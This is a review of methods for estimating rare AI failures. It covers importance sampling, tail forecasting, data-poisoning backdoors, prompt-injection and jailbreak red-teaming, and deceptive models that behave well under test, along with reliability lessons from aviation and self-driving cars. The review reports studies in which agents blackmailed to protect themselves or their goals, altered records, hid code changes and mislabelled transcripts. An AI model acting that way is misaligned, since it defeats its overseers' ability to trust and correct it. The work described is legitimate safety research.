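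Parulekar and Liu also criticise how Wu and Hilton handled estimates of zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu instead use a family of losses that stay finite at zero, so they can score the raw estimates. For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers' raw estimates were often zero.

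No method was precise for individual tokens. The standard deviation of the errors across tokens was between 0.6 and 3.1 powers of ten, so estimates were typically off by a factor of four to more than a thousand. Splitting may reach some activations that no text can produce. The reference values are also rough at the bottom of the range, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion strings. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety guarantee.

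### Scoring the severity of whole replies

Splitting also works without access to a model's internals if the model's closeness to the event can be measured from its replies. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used reply length as the severity score and estimated how often it would reach 20,000 tokens. They generated prompts with a fixed rule that turns 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens, so the random steps could change the numbers slightly.

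For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 878 tokens. The next two levels, each reached by a tenth of the replies in its set, were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000. The estimated probability that a reply reaches 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000, from 3,700 calls. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 calls. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have received no text.

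In four comparisons on open models, the average estimates agreed with plain sampling, but Eshra and colleagues did not check estimates of much smaller probabilities. The estimates also apply only to the artificial prompts. One Nemotron model gave overlong replies 54.5% of the time when the prompts were built from its own token representations, but only 0.9% of the time when they were built from another model's. Tests on realistic prompts, such as OpenAI's deployment simulation, avoid this problem but become less precise when events are rare.

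Length is a convenient score because a reply has to pass 8,000 tokens before it can reach 20,000. Many harms have no such intermediate stages. Model B in the earlier example replies exactly as model A does until it receives a critical input, so a score based on replies would not show splitting which samples are closer to harm, and the tester would have to return to passive sampling.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the score from labelled examples. An existing safety model converts each conversation into an internal representation, and the score measures how close that representation is to those of known failures. Splitting estimates how often conversations fall in a high-scoring region, and a correction accounts for harmless conversations inside the region and failures outside it. For example, if 2 in 10,000 conversations fall in the region, 90% of those are failures,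 and the region contains half of all failures, then the failure rate is 0.0002 × 0.9/0.5, or 3.6 in 10,000.

They tested this on simulated groups of users in which a known fraction were attackers. When attackers made up at least one user in 1,000, the average error was 2.6% of the reference values, which were uncertain by about 28%. To choose among possible scores without knowing the true rate, they computed the KL divergence of each score's distribution on ordinary conversations from its distribution on failures. This ranked six types of score roughly in order of accuracy. The correction requires labelled failures from the kind of use under test, so both the score and the correction could miss a failure unlike any of these.

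### Rare harmful replies to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's randomly sampled replies to the same request are harmful. They first gave five openly available chat models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without any special wording to get around the models' training. For each request, they compared the greedy reply, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, with 10,000 random ones, and used another model to judge which were harmful.

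| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one reply per request would therefore miss most of the requests that a persistent user could eventually get answered. However, the right-hand column is sensitive to errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies, a request that produced only harmless replies would still have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

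Ten thousand replies per request is too many for routine testing, so the researchers use importance sampling. They sample replies from a proposal distribution, which is a copy of the model altered to comply more often. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They can also blend the copy with the original so that any reply the original might give can still be sampled.

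The ideal proposal would generate only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original model does. This is the distribution P_A from the theorems on testing. Angell and colleagues look for the copy G with the lowest KL(P_A||G). The entropy of P_A is the same for every copy, so they can compare cross-entropies without estimating the divergence itself.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling to produce matching estimates. It needed 500 replies for harms with a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 replies from the original model would contain no such harm 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and the reduction in replies was largest where these were rarest.

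The comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, because 10,000 replies from the original model would almost never contain a harmful one. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which they had found no harmful replies. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it can measure only the kinds of harm that the altered copy produces and the judge detects.

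A precise estimate for one request may be little help in predicting how often similar requests get harmful replies. Angell and colleagues took 309 of the requests and had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording. If users used the 26 wordings equally often, the average probability would be at least 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

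### Extrapolating from the worst requests

A few requests can account for most of the harm, so a developer needs to know how likely the worst request in real use is to cause harm. Jones and colleagues forecast this from the highest probabilities of harm in a test set. To account for requests that the test was too small to include, they use a formula from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The formula describes how the highest probabilities should grow as the number of requests increases.

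For example, suppose the probability of a harmful reply is above one in a million for 1% of requests, above one in 100,000 for 0.1%, and above one in 10,000 for 0.01%. If this pattern continues, the probability is above 10% for one request in ten million, and a service that receives 100 million requests will get about ten such requests. A test on 10,000 requests can show the start of the pattern but not whether it continues. If a separate kind of request made up one in a million and always produced a harmful reply, it would be absent from 99% of such tests, and a curve fitted to their results would not account for it.

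Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts rest on assumptions about the tail, and suggest testing the fit and adding margins for uncertainty. They compare forecasting with optimising prompts to cause failures. An optimiser may find failures too rare to occur in use, and may miss others because it searches the wrong kind of prompt or stops too early. They also propose tracking the highest probability of harm while a model is in use, so that the developer can update the forecast before a failure happens.

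Jones and colleagues had avoided sampling thousands of replies by using the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful reply. Angell and colleagues replaced this stand-in with their own estimates and tested a forecast on 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30% of the requests to predict the chance that the worst of the rest would exceed a given level of risk, and the predictions were accurate. The test was fairly easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both.

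Longer forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the tail, and Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily an estimate of that shape can go wrong. The usual formula for the share of values above a high threshold that exceed it by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale and ξ is the tail index. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative ξ means that the values have an upper limit. Zhou gave four chat models 30,000 prompts each, scored the replies with a toxicity classifier, and asked whether models with similar averages had different tail indices.

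Three apparent findings turned out to be false. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. All four models then seemed to have very heavy tails, with indices of about 0.9 to 1.2. This was an artefact of the classifier, whose scores cannot exceed 1 and so cluster just below it. After Zhou converted the scores to log odds, the indices were between −0.18 and 0. Finally, two models differed clearly at one of five thresholds, but not at neighbouring ones.

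Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the tail index ξ takes at least 1,570 values above the threshold for each model, or 31,400 prompts per model if the threshold is the top 5%. Yet an error of 0.1 can make a long-range forecast badly wrong. At ten scale units beyond the threshold, the formula gives a probability 22 times as high for ξ = 0.1 as for ξ = 0, and at 20 units, about 8,000 times as high.

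Zhou's results support the checks that Jones and colleagues recommend, and suggest that a forecast far beyond the size of the test needs a wide margin of error. They do not refute Jones and colleagues, who measured the probability of harm for each request, while Zhou measured the toxicity of single replies. Zhou's study also had only one pair of models similar enough to compare, and the difference between them, 0.095, was just below the minimum Zhou had set in advance.

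### Using the model's internals when search finds nothing

Importance sampling over inputs estimates the probability of failure as zero when the search cannfind a failure, even if failures exist. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that outputs a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, but treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of that string's probability, 2^(−256).

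In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could write fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them and continue to behave well.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating the probabilities of rare harmful outputs from the network's internal structure. In Hilton's example, three neurons might each activate on a different detail of a news article, and the model might misbehave only if all three activate. If each activates on one input in 100 and they are independent, the probability that all three activate is one in a million, and the tester can calculate this without finding an input that activates them all. The tester still has to supply a distribution of inputs that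 could include a convincing article, perhaps by choosing the names in it at random, but doesn't have to write the article.

Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate. With an importance-sampling estimate, this amounts to training on the failures that the search found, which developers already do. With an estimate based on activations, it might remove a failure without any example of it. If that worked, the rarity of a harm would not set a minimum on how many harmful examples developers need to train it away.

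A rough estimate of how often a model acts catastrophically might be enough to distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one. A deceptive model that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested will sometimes misjudge whether it is. The Alignment Research Center expects such a model to act catastrophically far more often than a harmless one would by accident.

One simple method passes a normal distribution through the network layer by layer. It approximates each layer's actual output with the normal distribution that has the lowest KL divergence from it, which is the one with the same mean and covariance. More flexible versions describe activations as sums of independent features, also chosen by KL divergence. Because KL divergence is an average, it gives little weight to a feature that matters only in rare catastrophes. The Alignment Research Center regards finding a better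 measure as a major open problem.

A more serious flaw is that the approach treats layers as independent when they may not be. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes/no function of the input, and the next computes it again and checks that the answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that models each layer separately will treat them as two independent coin tosses and estimate the probability of agreement as one half. The Alignment Research Center calls the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for this reason, and wants methods that model the whole computation at once.

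There is also little experimental evidence. Hilton said in October 2025 that search-based methods still outperformed activation-based ones on language models. Parulekar and Liu's later results are more favorable to activation-based methods, but the methods they tested use only the final activations and still draw random samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that tracks the mean, variance and higher-order statistics of the activations from layer to layer instead of sampling. Its theorem applies to very wide networks with random weights, and only on average over those weights. Hilton expects trained networks to be much harder, because an algorithm would have to find the structure that training created.

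Accurately estimating the probabilities of rare outputs is at least NP-hard in general, so no fast method is likely to work for every network. Hilton conjectures that an algorithm using a network's structure can match random sampling if it receives suitable advice, such as the location of a hidden trigger. The Alignment Research Center hopes to obtain that advice by following the training process, because training created the network's structure. Neither Hilton nor the center has shown that this is possible for a trained language model.

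The method would also need an automatic detector of catastrophic outputs. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker, trusted model with more time to examine each output. If the detector has even a small chance of recognising a harmful plan, the estimate can still distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one. If the detector has no chance of recognising the plan, and the model under test can predict this, the estimate will miss the danger. It will also miss the danger if the model produces harmful outputs only on a particular input that the testers cannot produce, because the correct harm rate on their distribution could then be zero.

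## Experiments on how few examples change behaviour on rare inputs

Angell and colleagues measured rare harmful replies that safety training had not removed. A developer who wants to remove them needs to know how many examples that takes. Passive sampling alone would take about a million cases to find one example of a one-in-a-million input. Developers can also write examples, search for failures or rely on the model to generalise, and researchers have tested all three. Most of the tests were small, and by the rule of three, a model with no failures in 100 tests may still fail 3% of the time.

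### A few hundred examples of a known input

In a data-poisoning attack, someone plants documents in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a trigger phrase appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents such an attack needs. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. These documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

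They scored the output by its perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy per token, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. Larger models train on more text, so the 250 documents made up one token in 29,000 for the smallest model and one in 620,000 for the largest, but this made almost no difference to the attack.

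The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a chat model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the ordinary data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Suppose 250 examples are also enough to teach a model to refuse one kind of dangerous request, and one in a billion of the requests it receives is of that kind. A developer would need about 250 billion random requests to collect that many examples, but could write them instead if they already knew about that kind of request.

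The attack needs few examples because the attacker picks the input in advance. A developer has to prevent harm on inputs that nobody has picked, and 250 examples of one trigger may not change the model's behaviour on those. In the fine-tuning experiments, the models mostly still refused when a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger. This precision helps an attacker stay hidden, but a developer needs refusals that carry over to every rewording. At 250 documents per kind, 25,000 written documents would be enough for the 100 unrelated kinds of danger in the earlier example, but only if the developer could list all 100.

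The trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text, but all 300 prompts used to measure the attack contained it. The test therefore measured the response to the trigger directly, and could have missed exceptions affecting fewer than about 1% of triggered prompts. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. More complex behaviour may take more examples. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, so a developer who adds a few hundred safety examples early in training can't assume their effect will last.

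### Searching for failures

If the developer doesn't know which inputs cause failures, directed search may find them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, each starting from a random pose.

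Searching for failures requires information about which cases are closer to failure, and an agent that almost never fails provides very little of it. Uesato and colleagues got this information from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed more often during training. They trained a network on those failures to predict how likely a starting condition was to cause a failure. They then drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

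| Task | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with directed search |
|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Estimate the driving failure rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate to within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, and those for estimating a rate are for 95% confidence. The search reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure far more than the number needed to estimate the rate, because it can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind. To check the humanoid estimates, Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million random episodes, enough to detect a failure rate of about one in seven million.

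They did not retrain the agents on the failures they found, but they used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing could not rank 36 of the versions because it produced no failures for them. Directed search picked a version that failed less than a third as often as the one random testing would have selected.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which reran every starting condition that had made the agent fall during training. It usually found a failure faster than random testing did, but it found none for one of the five humanoid agents, even though that agent still fell from other poses. They point out that an agent can learn to handle the cases it trained on and still fail in others.

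The predictor also relies on the final agent failing in much the same way as its earlier versions. That is plausible when the failure is a loss of balance, but the predictor would not help with a failure that appeared only late in training.

### Training on the failures that a search finds

Adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model fails, adds them to the training data, retrains the model, and then repeats the search. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this on a deliberately simple task, continuing a story without injuring any characters. One model wrote sentences, and a classifier rejected those that seemed to describe an injury. The classifier failed when it accepted a sentence that did describe one.

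The search had three rounds. Contractors first wrote examples that fooled the classifier, then a language model paraphrased them, and finally contractors used a tool that suggested word changes to lower the classifier's score. The resulting 18,910 examples replaced about 11% of the ordinary training data, so the total stayed the same.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It made no visible difference on random cases. Of 100,033 random snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these.

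That is about one miss in 50,000 snippets, close to the test's detection limit of about one in 33,000. If training had halved the expected number of misses from two to one, there would still have been a 26% chance of seeing two or more. With a tenfold improvement, the chance would have been only 2%. The test is therefore good evidence against a very large improvement on random cases, but not against a modest one.

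The team was later more pessimistic. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that one team member needed only about 40 minutes to write an example of a blatant injury that the final classifier accepted. The team suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, most of which were borderline cases. They recommend training on the worst failures and retraining much more often, so that a recognisable style soon stops working for the attacker.

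OpenAI has since retrained attackers and defenders together on a much larger scale, with computing power similar to that of its main reinforcement-learning runs. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a message, web page or file to make an AI system disobey its user or developer. The attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defending models earned one when they resisted it and completed their task. OpenAI then included the attacks in GPT-5.6's training.

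GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one hard class of attacks, while GPT-5.1, an earlier model that had not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker, resisted 5.2%. The two models also differ in other ways, so training on such attacks may not account for the whole gain. In a more controlled experiment, a smaller model resisted held-out attacks better after training against an attacker that kept learning than after training against a fixed one.

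Wallace and colleagues also tested how far the improvement carried over. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks, then tested it on the stronger half, on one dataset held out from each domain, and on coding agents, a domain left out of training entirely. On these tests, resistance rose to between just over 50% and 89%. When the attacker model searched for new injections in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from that competition, except one that was scored incorrectly. However, those attacks dated from 2025, so their writers could not have adapted them to GPT-5.6.

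These tests consisted entirely of prompt injections, many selected because they worked, though such attacks may be rare in ordinary use. About 75 attacks are enough to detect a failure rate of 4%, but not a weakness that only one attack in a million would expose. The attacker might never produce such an attack. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they used many defenders at once. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety when attacker and defender train together, and warns that this loss may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar attacks.

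A less resource-intensive approach is consistency training, which teaches a model to treat a disguised request the same way as the plain one. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two versions, one that matches the model's internal activations on the two requests and one that matches its replies. The table gives the share of fixed-template attacks that succeeded on held-out harmful requests.

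| Model | Before training | After matching activations | After matching replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Each result of 0.0% has a 95% interval that reaches 3.8%, about what 100 tests would give. The improvements are real and mostly large, but a model that scored 0.0% could still comply with one disguised request in 30. These results can't show whether the training also removed much rarer failures.

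Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by a keyword search and 2.7% when scored by a language-model judge. The before-and-after figures within one study are more reliable because the same judge scored both.

A developer may also have to repeat the search for every new model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models on 25 mixtures of data, varying the random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). They gave every model the same attack prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one. The failure rates of two models had a correlation of 0.984 when the models shared the first stage of training and differed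 only in the seed for safety training. When the first stage used the same data but a different seed, the correlation fell to 0.811. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of such pairs. With 20 replies per prompt, they could reliably detect a failure on a given prompt only if it occurred at least 14% of the time. Rarer failures might differ between models by more or by less.

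### Sampling near the edge of safety

Sometimes a developer can calculate which cases will be informative. In the earlier example of a drug with an unknown dangerous dose, the useful labels were those close to the threshold. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a racing car. They trained a network to judge whether the car can still stay on the track, given its position, speed, steering and other measurements. A safety filter then uses the network to correct the driver when necessary.

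The most informative training cases are the ones where the car barely stays on the track. When such a car touches the edge, it must be moving parallel to it, or it would cross. Dallas and colleagues find these points and run the equations of motion backwards from them to get the earlier states from which a driver can barely keep the car on the track. These include states where the car is far from the edge but moving fast.

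In every network's training data, 40% of the samples came from the interior of the safe region. The other 60% came either from these calculated paths or uniformly from the track's boundary. After short training, using the calculated samples instead of the boundary samples reduced the failure rate from 66% to 30% for a two-layer network, and from 50% to 45% for a three-layer one. Longer training narrowed the gap and brought the failure rate down to 8%.

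The calculated samples also worked better than uniform samples when data was limited. Dallas and colleagues compared each network's safe region with that of a reference network trained for much longer and on more samples. They measured overlap as the area the two regions shared divided by the total area they covered. For two-layer networks, the overlap was 0.72 with 45,000 samples from the calculated paths and 0.52 with 45,000 uniform samples. Increasing the uniform samples to 60,000 did not improve the overlap, which was 0.51.

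Failures were common in this study. Even the lowest rate was 8%, which fewer than 40 trial runs would be enough to detect. The study supports choosing samples near the boundary but does not test states as rare as one in a million. The method also requires equations for the system and a precise definition of failure. Engineers can define the edge of a track mathematically, but nobody has an equation for the boundary between harmless and dangerous requests to a chatbot.

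### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models generalise beyond their training examples, sometimes in ways that developers do not want. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, could make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers to general test questions from 0.0% to 40.7%. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty raised the honesty score above its original level, but 20.8% to 24.2% of answers to the general questions were still misaligned.

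A learner that treated every input as unrelated to every other could not behave like this, so the effect is direct evidence that the hard case in learning theory, with its many unrelated answers, poorly describes how these models learn. But the developer doesn't choose which inputs the model treats as related. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage was broad but uneven, affecting some questions much more than others. The model's activations on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere, but found no strong example.

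The test questions in these experiments were unlike the training data but not rare. Six answers would be enough to reveal an effect of 40.7% 95% of the time. The experiments do not show whether narrow training also changes a model's response to inputs that come up once in a million conversations. A safety fix could also have unwanted effects on those inputs, and an ordinary test would be too small to detect them.

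### Training on principles and explanations

If narrow bad examples can spread bad behaviour, good examples might spread good behaviour to situations the developer has not foreseen. In *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026), Anthropic tested this in simulated workplaces where an AI agent could protect itself or its goals by blackmailing someone. Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation.

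One way to remove the failure is to train on scenarios that resemble the test. Anthropic also trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and receives advice with the reasons behind it. According to a summary of the results, 3 million tokens of these conversations achieved the same improvement as 84 million tokens of scenarios like those in the test, or 28 times less data. If each conversation had 1,000 tokens, 3 million tokens would be about 3,000 conversations.

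The difference between the advice and the test also makes the result easier to interpret. A model trained on imitations of a test may learn only to recognise the test, as Redwood Research suspected of its classifier. That explanation is less plausible here, where the training data describe a person's dilemma and the test puts the AI in control of a company's email.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, together with fictional stories about a well-behaved AI. *Teaching Claude why* reports that this reduced misaligned behaviour more than threefold, although the documents were unrelated to the test scenarios. Anthropic argues that documents can discuss principles carefully and at a length that does not fit easily into a conversation. Training on a wider range of safety-related tasks also improved generalisation.

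These scenarios are presumably rare in real use, but every test run used one. A perfect score in 1,000 runs would put an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate, and only for those scenarios. The results are strong evidence that a modest amount of training on reasons can change behaviour in a situation absent from the training data, but much weaker evidence about how many such situations the training covers.

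Anthropic is relying on this kind of generalisation. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. The earlier version was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, but a firm rule works only for a danger that someone has anticipated. Anthropic hopes the explanations will enable the model to work out the right response to other dangers.

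Good results on the known scenarios do not show whether that bet is right. In a follow-up to the blackmail research, Anthropic simulated a wide range of deployments and described four other ways AI agents had misbehaved. Agents altered records, hid a change to code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. The blackmail test would not have revealed any of these, however many times Anthropic ran it.

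## Evidence from systems in use

A system in use encounters situations at their real frequencies, including some that no tester thought to include, so its record can reveal failures that tests missed. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long asked how much they can conclude from such a record, because they need software that fails so rarely that no practical test could confirm it.

### Ultra-reliable software

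The usual requirement for a critical system in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not extravagant, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That chance is for a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

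In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once every ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years on average.

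A clean record is also weak evidence about the distant future. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For a 50% chance of lasting another billion, the observer needs to have seen a billion clean hours or have strong evidence from elsewhere.

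Repairing faults as they appear is too slow a way to reach very low failure rates. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after one bug was removed to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to reveal common faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

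A good record with earlier products is only weak evidence that the next one will be safe. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. If a developer's training method has produced ten safe models in a row, the next has a 92% chance of being safe by this formula. The formula assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones, which is optimistic if the new model is much more capable.

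Redundancy doesn't avoid the need for extensive testing, because separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs. Suppose three teams write separate versions, the majority decides each output, and each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would if failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli add that a test can expose strong dependence between versions, but showing that the dependence is negligible would take as much testing as the original problem.

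Aviation therefore relies heavily on design. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), tells manufacturers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however improbable, and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. This usually takes a combination of backup systems, physical separation, warnings, crew procedures and safety margins. For complex software, manufacturers also check the requirements, design and code systematically for errors. Calculated probabilities supplement engineering judgement but don't replace it.

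When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, the avionics software standard set no numerical limits on software errors, because no available method could support them. They thought this amounted to requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting weaker evidence. They describe an alternative from British nuclear regulation. Operators could not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed other protection as well. The problem persists, and Strigini (2025) says in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are unlikely enough are often wrong.

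None of this sets a universal limit on what testing can show. In a 2011 follow-up, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who thought they had claimed one, and said that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt shifted to whether the simulation and the scoring were right. Butler and Finelli had already noted that if a system receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Language models are closer to this case than flight controls are, because a developer can run many copies at once on stored inputs.

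### Self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers in the United States. The figure comes from applying the rule of three to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over 12 years to cover the distance, but 10,000 cars would take about 46 days. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

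A shorter record can still support claims about more frequent crashes. Suppose human drivers have a certain kind of injury crash once in a million miles, or about 50 times in 50 million miles. If a fleet has ten such crashes over that distance, its rate is 80% lower, with a 95% interval from 63% to 90%. The same record is weak evidence about deaths. Human drivers would cause about 0.5 deaths over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a 58% chance of causing none. To claim fewer deaths, the company would have to assume that deaths fall along with injuries, which may be wrong if the remaining crashes are of an unusual kind.

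The comparison also depends on accurate figures for human drivers, which should come from similar roads and weather. If people report only some of their crashes while the company counts all of its own, the cars will look worse than they are. Miles driven with old software support the claim only if the new software is at least as safe.

### A billion queries a day

Language models can accumulate cases much faster than cars do. Suppose a service answers a billion queries a day and a certain failure affects one query in a billion. The chance of at least one failure is 63% in a day and 99.9% in a week. Over a year, the service will have about 365 failures.

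The same traffic supplies data. In three days, the service handles three billion queries, enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion if none of them fails. In 250 days, it receives about 250 queries of a kind that occurs once in a billion. That many examples were enough to plant a simple behaviour in the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues. But the developer has to separate these queries from an automated judge's false alarms, which would be far more numerous.

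### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can use past traffic to test a model before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes names and other identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use, and the rates found serve as forecasts. After release, the team compares these forecasts with the rates in real traffic.

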